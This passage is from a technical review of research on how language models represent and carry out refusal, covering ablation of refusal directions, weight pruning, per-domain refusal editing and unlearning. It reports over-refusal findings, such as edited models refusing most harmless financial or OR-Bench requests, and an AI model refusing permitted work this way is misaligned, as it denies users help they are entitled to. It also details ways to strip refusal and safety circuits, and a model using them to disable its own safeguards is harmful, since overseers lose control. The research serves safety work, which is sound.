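where $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which the latent is active. They ranked the latents by this score and compared the top 1,000 for each set, out of 16,384 in each of three layers of Gemma. The reusable core they describe consists of the latents common to all 11 sets. The more specialised latents form a tail, which includes some for repeated legal disclaimers in refusals to give professional advice.

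Two refusal directions can use the same latents and still differ, because they combine them in different proportions. Suppose there are only two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that one type of refusal combines them as (3, 1) and another as (1, 3). The cosine similarity between these two combinations is 0.6. If a later layer triggers refusal when the sum of the two coordinates is high, both directions have the same effect, since each adds 4 to the sum. If the wording depends on the first coordinate minus the second in another layer, the directions have opposite effects, changing that difference by 2 and −2.

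Two results support this account. Rebuilding each set's direction from its refusal latents gave vectors with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 to the original. Steering Gemma with an average of ten latents per set recovered most of the effect, and at the highest strength the model refused 71% to 100% of harmful requests. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

The size of the core is less certain. The study reports that between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer, but its own pairwise counts make this impossible. A latent in all 11 lists must also be in the overlap between every pair of lists, and the smallest overlaps are 787, 767 and 731.

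Even these lower limits may be too high. Few latents are active at once, so the bottom of a list of 1,000 may be latents that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Ties could then put the same irrelevant latents on every list. Some kinds of harm also have few unique latents, with only 2 to 6 for hate speech and 7 to 19 for crimes.

A latent's apparent subject can be misleading too. The researchers had GPT-4 label latents from the prompts that activated them most. When GPT-4 saw only prompts about crimes, it labelled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests". It described the same latent as a detector of missing input when it saw all the datasets, and as a detector of requests to translate or transcribe attached media when it saw the set of impossible tasks. A developer who suppressed this latent to change how a model handles malware might alter the model's replies about missing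 attachments.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide better causal evidence that different directions can rely on the same components. They derived refusal directions in three ways for two small models. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the subcircuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. A subcircuit found for one direction also reproduced most of the effect of another, while random subcircuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%. However, all three methods targeted general refusal of harmful requests, so the experiment does not show that self-harm and cyber refusals share a subcircuit.

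### Removing a direction

The results of ablation were much less uniform than those of steering. Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and tested the models on harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts from all 11 sets. The table gives the percentage of refusals that turned into answers for four of the single-set directions and two kinds of mixture.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
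|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Unsafe requests (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Even mixture of all 11 sets, average of five | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Direction reported as mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most single-set directions transferred poorly. The main exceptions were in Qwen, where the XSTest direction changed 73.5% of refusals according to the main text and 91.8% according to the appendix. Llama's smaller figures may be too high, since its test used prompts that a Qwen model had refused, some of which Llama might have answered anyway.

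The researchers take the last row as evidence of a shared core that a mixture of sets captures better than any one set. But according to the appendix, the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five attempts with a more selective choice of prompts, not averages for an even mixture. The Qwen figure comes from WildGuardMix alone, with a different selection of prompts from the one that scored 12.5%. The results show that one direction can account for most refusals, but not that combining domains makes it effective.

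The paper's statement that ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse comes from a separate experiment, with a different safety direction and different test prompts. It seems to contradict the figures above because removing the WildGuardMix direction changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. After the ablation in the separate experiment, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crimes, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and at most 15% in the other harm-related sets. It still refused 34% to 45% in the four sets unrelated to harm. This suggests that most harm refusals depend on something that other refusals need less. The result is effectively one row of a cross-effect matrix, and showing whether self-harm, weapons and cyber affect one another equally would require a row for each.

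Simple geometry may explain why adding a direction works so much more reliably than removing it. Let $c$ be a shared refusal direction of length 1, and $r$ another direction of length 1 whose cosine with $c$ is $\rho$. Adding $\alpha r$ moves the activations $\alpha\rho$ units along $c$. If the model's own refusal signal is $s$ units along $c$, ablating $r$ leaves

$$s(1 - \rho^2)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, adding 100 units of $r$ supplies 50 units of the shared signal, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Ablating $r$ leaves 75% of the signal in place, which may also be enough. This cannot be the full explanation, because hate speech and crimes have a cosine of 0.92 in Gemma but very different ablation results.

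### Several directions that work independently

Models may also have more than one mechanism for refusing, so that removing one leaves others working. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found whole regions of activation space in which every direction affects refusal. They call such a region a *concept cone*. It contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

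$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

In the example with two latents, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both lie in the cone formed by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although some directions in the larger cones had little effect. Bigger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions.

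The directions in a cone could still all affect refusal through a single mechanism. The researchers looked for directions that are *representationally independent*, meaning that ablating one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. They found several, each generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together weakened refusals further, and eventually had a larger effect than ablating the usual difference-of-means direction. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers gave no such gain, so the independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal.

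These results don't show that any direction handles a particular domain. Several backup mechanisms that each serve all domains could produce them just as well as one mechanism for weapons and another for self-harm. The researchers also acknowledge that optimising every direction on the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge or for safety

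The comparison between harmful and impossible requests is more reliable when the prompts are otherwise alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one group, the prompts ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress and the user's building manager. A model should decline the first because there is no number to find, decline the second to protect the neighbour's privacy, and answer the other two.

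The researchers subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its matching refusal, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The highest cosine similarity between the two directions at any layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave 0.78 and 0.72. These values are well above the average of 0.42 between harm-related and other directions in Joad and colleagues' study. Choosing the best layer raised them, but the closer matching of prompts probably did too. If so, the earlier figure makes the two types of refusal look more different than they are.

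The overlap was asymmetrical. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared mechanism. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe partly learned to detect invented names, which do not help identify privacy violations.

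They propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. The shared direction was associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions was associated with words about uncertainty on one side and law or privacy on the other. This difference became pronounced only in the last layers. That is partly a result of the method, because the researchers defined the axis as the difference between the two directions at the final layer. But they found a similar late divergence with axes taken from earlier layers, which is better evidence for their proposal.

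If the account is right, an edit to the model's middle layers could change all refusals, while an edit to later layers might change only the reasons given. The study cannot show whether the same is true across domains of harm, because its 213 groups include only 7 on self-harm crises, 13 on cybersecurity abuse and 6 on physical harm or weapons.

### Over-refusal and reasoning models

Developers often edit refusal to reduce over-refusal, which may depend on yet other directions. Joad and colleagues' "over-refusal" direction does not test this, because they computed it from XSTest's unsafe prompts. But when they compared harmless requests the model had refused with harmless requests it had answered, the resulting direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the harm-related direction.

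Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found more overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of 0.41. The over-refusal directions also varied with the task, such as translating a sensitive sentence or judging its sentiment. Ablating the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so it was a poor way to make the model less cautious about harmless requests.

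All these experiments used models that answer directly. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this text contributes to refusal alongside the activations. Steering had less effect when the written reasoning was held fixed than when the model could rewrite it. In such models, an edit's effect on refusals in any domain may therefore depend on whether the edit also changes the reasoning.

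## Producing harmful answers: removing the weights behind one type of harm

A model that does not refuse a harmful request still has to generate an answer, and it may use a separate mechanism to do so. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for this mechanism by *pruning*, or setting selected weights to zero. If the same weights matter for writing malware and hate speech, editing one behaviour will probably affect the other.

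### Scoring the weights

The researchers started with harmful answers to AdvBench requests, which they obtained from versions of each model that no longer refused. For each answer they computed the loss, which is high when the model considers the answer unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight $W$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $W$ changes. The importance score multiplies the two:

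$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(W)$. Removing a weight with a negative score would therefore make the harmful answer less likely, and removing one with a positive score would make it more likely. An earlier version of the method used the absolute value of the score, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of weight. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with negative scores.

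Some of those weights also matter for harmless tasks. The researchers therefore scored every weight a second time on ordinary Alpaca instructions and exempted the most important ones from pruning:

$$S = S_{\text{harm}} \setminus S_{\text{benign}}$$

They did use the absolute value for this second score, because they wanted to protect any weight that strongly influenced ordinary tasks in either direction.

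Here is an invented example with five weights:

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Change in loss if pruned | Importance for harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.75 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.01 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.40 |

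Suppose the researchers select the three weights with the most negative scores, A, B and D, and protect the two that matter most for harmless tasks, B and E. That leaves A and D to prune. Pruning them should raise the loss by 0.60, which cuts the probability of the harmful answer by about 45%, since $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. If the researchers had ignored the signs of the scores, their top three would have been A, C and B, and they would have pruned A and C. The effects of those two nearly cancel, so the probability would have fallen by only about 5%.

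These predictions are approximate. A gradient describes small changes, and the score treats each weight as if all the others stayed in place.

### What pruning did to harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. They pruned about 0.0005% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving credit for both willingness to answer and specific, usable detail. Chat models refuse most such requests even without pruning, so the researchers tested them under attacks that bypass refusal.

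In the hardest test, with refusal disabled, pruning could cut harmfulness by 92% to 97% on new AdvBench requests while lowering scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, by no more than 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Llama's score there fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The researchers may have pruned different amounts in the two tests, but the gap suggests that the weights found with one dataset don't include everything that supports harmful answers in another. Under five other kinds of attack, pruning reduced harmfulness by between 32% and more than 99%.

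Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability, so the choice of weights matters. When the researchers kept the small set of top-ranked weights and pruned the next-ranked ones instead, harmfulness still fell, though by less, so the mechanism extends beyond that small set.

They also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way. Harmful answers then deteriorated at roughly the same rate as factual accuracy, so the method does not cleanly isolate every ability.

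### Transfer between kinds of harm

The experiment most relevant to targeted edits covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The researchers used answers about one kind of harm to score weights for pruning, then measured harmful answers about another kind. They excluded from scoring any request that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for any one kind of harm, such as malware, substantially reduced harmful answers about every other kind, including hate speech and adult content.

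This is strong evidence against fully separate mechanisms, but it is compatible with a shared core that has domain-specific parts. Testing for such parts would require checking whether pruning hate-speech weights reduces hate speech more than pruning malware weights does.

The method may also tend to prune weights that different types of harm share. Writing malware takes programming skill, which harmless tasks use too, so exempting the weights needed for harmless tasks would tend to protect the weights behind that skill. The weights left to prune are likely to be those that distinguish harmful answers in general from harmless ones.

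Pruning shows whether a model needs certain weights to produce harmful answers, but not whether those weights are sufficient. They surely are not, since the model also needs ordinary language and knowledge of the subject. The weights are not absolutely necessary either, because further training on harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. Many of the new answers, however, looked like instructions but lacked usable content.

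The researchers also compared the sets of weights directly. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(P, Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

If the malware set is A, D and F and the hate-speech set is A, D and G, they share two of four distinct weights and the index is 0.5. The overlap between a harm set and a set found from TriviaQA answers was nearly zero, and sets for two kinds of harm consistently overlapped more than that. TriviaQA answers are short facts, while harmful answers are often long instructions, so some of the overlap between harms may reflect the form of the answer. Harmless instructions of similar length would have been a stricter control, although exempting the weights important for Alpaca should have dealt with part of the problem.

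None of the five categories is self-harm, though some of the test requests were for suicide instructions. The transfer results may therefore apply to such instructions, but they provide little evidence about how an edit would affect conversations with someone in distress.

### Recognising, explaining and refusing after pruning

Orgad and colleagues then asked whether the pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. The pruned models refused many of these questions too, so the researchers had to bypass refusal to obtain the first four rows of this table:

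| Measure | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to judge a request | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
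| Refusals when asked to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that producing harmful content is distinct from understanding it. The models kept much more of their ability to recognise and explain harm than to produce it. But Llama's judgement suffered more than this conclusion suggests, since after pruning it called nearly a third of harmless requests harmful. The refusals are a larger side effect, and pruned Qwen would be almost useless to a content moderator because it usually declined even to say whether a request was harmful.

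Pruning also changed how the models responded to harmless questions on subjects close to harmful ones. The researchers tested financial advice, where models learn to refuse requests on topics such as insider trading. Llama's refusals of harmless financial questions rose from 2% to 70%. The two Qwen models rarely refused, but they apologised in 73% and 46% of cases, usually before answering. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by only about 4 points, so a developer relying on standard ability tests would have missed the change.

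When the researchers made the reverse edit, removing weights behind refusal, the models produced more harmful answers, as expected, but their understanding of harm also got worse. The share of harmful requests that Qwen 14B judged harmful fell from 99% to 63% with one method and to 18% with another. The model sometimes gave absurd reasons for calling a request harmful, such as the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software".

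This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models trained to accept harmful instructions keep their internal harmfulness signal. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues read the signal from the activations, whereas Orgad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict. A model might still encode harmfulness but be worse at reporting it.

Producing harmful answers, refusing, recognising harm and explaining it also relied on largely different weights. The Jaccard index between any two of these sets of weights was below 0.033. If the sets were the same size, they would share at most about 6% of their weights, whereas random sets this small would share almost none. The researchers acknowledge that the abilities may still depend on each other indirectly, so pruning for one could affect another.

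The weights behind refusal were also more concentrated than those behind harmful answers. For refusal, pruning weights in a few consecutive layers, between 11% and 16% of the model, was enough to produce the full effect. For harmful answers, the full effect required pruning in half of Llama's layers, and no continuous half of either Qwen model was enough. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a gate in front of a more widely distributed ability. On this account, editing the gate could change refusals across domains without removing the ability to produce any kind of harmful answer.

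### How alignment training changes the weights

The separation between harmful answers and general ability seems to develop largely during *alignment training*, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Orgad and colleagues tracked it across successive training stages of Olmo 3 7B. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering the TriviaQA score by at most 5 percentage points.

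| Latest stage of training | Refusal mechanism intact | Refusal mechanism disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 37.1% | – |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning worked mainly by increasing refusals, so much of the benefit disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. After training on pairs of answers, pruning also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment training first creates the refusal mechanism and then concentrates this ability in a compact set of weights.

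Other models fit this account to varying degrees. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 12% when refusal was disabled. But in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, before any chat training, pruning reduced harmfulness by 93.5% with refusal intact. The researchers think Qwen's original training text contained examples of refusals. They say a more controlled experiment is needed to establish which part of alignment training causes the change.

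Model size also affected how well pruning separated harmful answers from general ability. It failed in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 but worked well in the two largest versions. Orgad and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may share more weights as models grow, so an edit to one is more likely to affect the others. They suggest that this sharing could also explain emergent misalignment, which they reduced by pruning weights identified using narrow sets of bad advice.

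### Whether safety has components of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this picture in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied fine-tuning and found no cleanly separable safety subspace, meaning no set of directions used only for safe behaviour.

However, the two results concern different things. Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights that a model needs to produce harmful answers. A model could have a compact set of such weights and still draw on its general abilities to respond safely. Llama shows some sign of this, because Orgad and colleagues could not remove its ability to recognise harm without also damaging its factual accuracy and coherence.

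Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, report that safe behaviour does have its own components. They used optimisation to search for the parts of a model that safety depends on, and found a circuit of 3.03% of the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. When they instead kept the circuit and excluded it from later fine-tuning for helpfulness, the model retained 96.5% of its safety.

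That last result is surprising because Ponkshe and colleagues cite two lines of earlier work in which freezing safety-related weights failed to keep models safe during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues may have found a more complete set of components, or their fine-tuning data may have been less likely to weaken safety. They treated safety as a single behaviour in these tests, so their circuit could contain separate parts for self-harm and cyber or use the same parts for both.

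### Adding refusal for one kind of harm

If domains have their own components, a developer should be able to make a model refuse more in one domain without affecting the others. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tried to add refusal by setting whole rows of weights to zero. Each row computes one output number in a layer's attention or MLP. They looked for rows that pushed the model towards answering harmful requests more than towards answering closely matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that ordinary language depends on.

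Editing Llama 3.1 8B for hate or crime raised its refusal rate for harmful requests in the edited domain to between 82% and 95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. As a control for one of their editing methods, the researchers zeroed random rows in the same layers. The refusal rate then averaged 27% for hate and 26% for crime, compared with 81% and 93% for the chosen rows.

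However, the matched requests understate the side effects of the edits. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder test of over-refusal, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, most of the methods had to remove so many rows that general ability collapsed and arithmetic accuracy fell to about zero.

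The added refusal also extended beyond hate and crime. The edited models refused 76% to 98% of requests on SorryBench, which covers 45 categories of harm. Eswar and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models had learned to refuse, not just to produce refusal-like phrases. But for a developer who wanted to change only one domain, it would be a sign of side effects.

The chosen rows overlap more between some domains than others. In Qwen3 8B, the Jaccard index was 0.445 between the rows for hate and crime and 0.287 between those for medical and legal requests, but at most 0.13 between a domain in one pair and a domain in the other. Yet when Eswar and colleagues used two different methods to choose rows for the same domain, the index between the two sets was only 0.03 to 0.06, and removing either set added refusal. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that two domains have separate mechanisms.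 The experiment shows that removing certain rows is sufficient to add refusal, but removing many other sets of rows might do the same.

A fuller test of side effects comes from *C-ΔΘ* (2026), in which researchers added refusal for one category at a time by changing weights within a selected circuit. They then measured refusals in several categories of SorryBench. These are the percentages of harmful requests that Gemma 3 4B refused:

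| Category edited | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 54.5 |
| Crime | 92.8 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
| Hate | 85.0 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 77.0 |
| Health | 93.9 | 96.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Legal | 85.6 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 79.1 |
| Sexual content | 92.2 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 86.1 |

Every edit increased refusals in every category. The health edit raised crime refusals by 30 points, slightly more than the crime edit did, and the crime edit raised hate refusals exactly as much as the hate edit did. The edits seem to differ more in strength than in target, which would be expected if they all acted on a shared core like the one Joad and colleagues describe. Every figure in the health and legal columns is a multiple of ten, so each column may be based on as few as ten requests and deserves less weight.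 The matrix also lacks a column for harmless requests, which would show any general rise in refusals.

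## Unlearning refusal in one domain: cybersecurity compared with general safety

Some developers want a model to refuse less in one domain. Many cybersecurity defenders have met high refusal rates in leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI offers vetted defenders models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes as trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. The company introduced a newer cyber model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November 2026. The GPT-5.5-Cyber announcement gives no results for other safety domains, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more permissive about self-harm or weapons.

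In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing refusals in one domain also changes them in others. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to stop refusing in either cybersecurity or safety, and compared each model's refusals in seven domains before and after.

Researchers usually use unlearning to remove knowledge, but here the aim was to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests in the chosen domain. The training made the model less likely to repeat its earlier refusals, without showing it any harmful answers to imitate. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned both models on answers that complied with such requests.

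### What each edit changed

The table shows the results of unlearning. Except for bias and toxicity, the first seven rows give the percentage of requests that the models refused, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bias and toxicity rows give the percentage of answers free of biased or toxic content, so a neutral answer counts as much as a refusal.

| Measure | Mistral before | Mistral, cyber edit | Mistral, safety edit | Qwen before | Qwen, cyber edit | Qwen, safety edit |
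|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |
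| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

In Mistral, the cyber edit nearly eliminated cyber refusals and lowered safety refusals from 94% to 64%, but changed the other domains little. The safety edit affected untargeted domains much more, lowering refusals in cyber and bias by 57 percentage points each, as much as it lowered safety refusals.

The asymmetry between cyber and safety was even greater in Qwen. The safety edit cut refusals by 80 points in both domains, while the cyber edit cut cyber refusals by 83 points and safety refusals by only 7. Qwen's safety edit also affected bias less than Mistral's did, but toxicity much more. The largest side effect of Qwen's cyber edit was a 10-point drop in refusals for sensitive content (nudity, violence and gore). When the researchers used fine-tuning instead of unlearning, safety refusals fell by 15 points and sensitive-content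 refusals by only 2.

Percentage points understate the damage in domains where the models seldom refused before the edits. Mistral originally refused only 28% of privacy requests, so it could not lose more than 28 points. The safety edit removed 66% of Mistral's original refusals in privacy and 64% in medical and legal matters, compared with 61% in safety itself. The counts behind these figures are small. The medical and legal percentages are consistent with a test of 96 requests, which would mean Mistral's refusals fell from 44 to 38 after the cyber edit and to 16 after the safety edit. The drop to 38 could easily be noise, but the drop to 16 is too large for that.

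A standard test of ability would not have revealed these effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, no unlearned model lost more than about one point. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, recommends testing a broad range of safety domains after unlearning refusals for any purpose.

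The over-refusal figures are harder to interpret. Rates of 42% and 51.5% are surprisingly high for harmless prompts, and XSTest also contains harmful ones. If the test included some of the harmful prompts, Qwen's fall to 10.5% would include the loss of correct refusals.

The size of the side effects also depends on when training stops. Mushtaq and colleagues tracked how far Qwen's probabilities for the first token of its answer moved from the original model's during the safety edit. The shift in the other domains kept growing as training continued, so the table shows each model only at the point where its training stopped.

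### Why the safety edit spread further

One likely reason is that "safety" was a much broader class than "cybersecurity". The cyber prompts came from two parts of one benchmark, CyberSecEval. One part contains requests for help with cyberattacks, and the other contains attempts to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs. The safety prompts came from several public collections. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to sort these prompts into categories and kept the ones it classified as about physical safety.

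The resulting class included both a request for nail bomb instructions and the question "Should I step in front of a truck?" Weapons and self-harm therefore share a row in the results, so the experiment cannot show whether an edit aimed at one would affect the other.

Training on many similar prompts can teach a model a narrow exception, such as answering requests about hacking. With varied prompts, the change is less likely to stay narrow. Training may favour broad changes in any case. For emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. The contrast between Mushtaq and colleagues' two edits may thus reflect the variety of the training prompts more than any difference between safety and cybersecurity. A safety edit trained only on similar weapons requests would help separate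 these explanations.

The sorting could also have spread the edit's effects directly to other domains. GPT-3.5 had to put each prompt in exactly one category, even if the prompt concerned both hacking and physical danger, and the paper reports no check of these classifications. The appendix, but not the main text, also lists the Do Not Answer dataset as a source of the safety prompts. The same dataset supplied the tests for privacy, medical and legal matters, and sensitive content. If it was a source, a shared style of prompt could explain some of the spread to those domains.

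Alternatively, all the domains may share one refusal mechanism, but cyber refusals may be easier to remove. Suppose a model refuses whenever a single signal is above zero, and the signal is typically 2 for cyber requests and 5 for safety requests. An edit that lowers the signal by 3 stops the cyber refusals and leaves the safety refusals intact. Stopping the safety refusals requires lowering the signal by at least 5, which also stops the cyber refusals. The cyber edit would look narrow and the safety edit broad, even though both acted on the same mechanism.

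Both models refused cyber requests less often than safety requests before any edit, as this explanation would predict. The privacy results fit it less well. The cyber edit did not change the refusal rate for privacy requests in either model. Both models refused fewer than a third of these requests to begin with, so if the explanation were right, many of those refusals should have been marginal and easy to remove.

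Some of the difference between Qwen's two edits could also come from the kind of training, because its safety edit needed a heavier form of training than the other edits. With lighter training, some refusals changed only in form. For example, when asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, the model replied with a web server's error page for forbidden access.

### Overlap at an early layer

Mushtaq and colleagues propose that an edit spreads to domains that the original model represents similarly to the edited one. For each domain, they recorded the activations at the end of 200 prompts and found the axis along which these varied most. They then measured the cosine similarity between that axis and the activations for prompts in the other domains. They used activations from layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the early-to-middle layers determine whether a model refuses.

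In Mistral, the cyber axis was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety axis overlapped with every other domain. This matches the side effects of the two edits in that model. The measure compares one domain's axis with the activations for another domain's prompts, so its value can differ between cyber to safety and safety to cyber, unlike the cosine between two directions. It could in principle explain an asymmetry in side effects.

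However, the evidence for the explanation is thin. The researchers describe a notable correlation between overlap and side effects but give no coefficient, and they show the comparison for only two edits in Mistral. In addition, the axis along which cyber prompts vary most may reflect their length or format rather than their subject.

Another weakness is that the comparison uses only one early layer, layer 5. Park and colleagues showed that a signal at right angles to the general-harm signal in one layer can strengthen the general-harm signal in later layers, so the comparison could miss overlap that develops after layer 5. Broader experiments have also found that similarity only weakly predicts side effects.

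### Repair and overshoot with retain sets

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety edit with a retain set of ordinary harmless instructions and refusals from the other domains. They tried several proportions and reported the best results. Each cell below gives the score before the edit, after the edit alone, and after the edit with a retain set.

| Domain | Mistral, unlearning | Mistral, fine-tuning | Qwen, unlearning | Qwen, fine-tuning |
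|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (edited) | 94 → 37 → 41 | 94 → 26 → 28 | 98 → 18 → 16 | 98 → 13 → 16 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 → 10 → 69.5 | 67 → 17 → 99 | 93 → 13 → 55 | 93 → 5 → 75 |
| Bias | 96.5 → 39.5 → 56.5 | 96.5 → 45 → 96 | 100 → 62 → 70 | 100 → 34.5 → 85 |
| Medical and legal | 46 → 17 → 26 | 46 → 30 → 53 | 42 → 33 → 37.5 | 42 → 22 → 45 |
| Privacy | 28 → 9.5 → 18 | 28 → 17 → 43 | 32 → 25 → 25 | 32 → 12 → 35.5 |

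The retain set barely interfered with the intended change, since safety refusals stayed within about 4 points of where the edit alone had put them. How well it protected the other domains varied a great deal. A simple measure is the share of the lost refusals that it restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{with retain set}} - r_{\text{edit alone}}}{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{edit alone}}}$$

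For bias in the unlearned Mistral model, this is (56.5 − 39.5)/(96.5 − 39.5), or 30%. The figure was 21% in the unlearned Qwen model, 77% in the fine-tuned Qwen model and 99% in the fine-tuned Mistral model. The retain set thus helped more with fine-tuning than with unlearning, but fine-tuning did more damage to Qwen's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score from 71.7 to 65.5 without the retain set and to 63.0 with it.

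Recovery can also exceed 100%. In the fine-tuned Mistral model, cyber refusals rose to 99%, far above the original 67%, and privacy refusals rose from 28% to 43%. This is probably because the retain set's examples from the other safety domains were all refusals, so they taught the model to refuse in those domains but not to keep answering the questions it had answered before. Adding harmless cyber questions with the original model's answers might prevent the overshoot.

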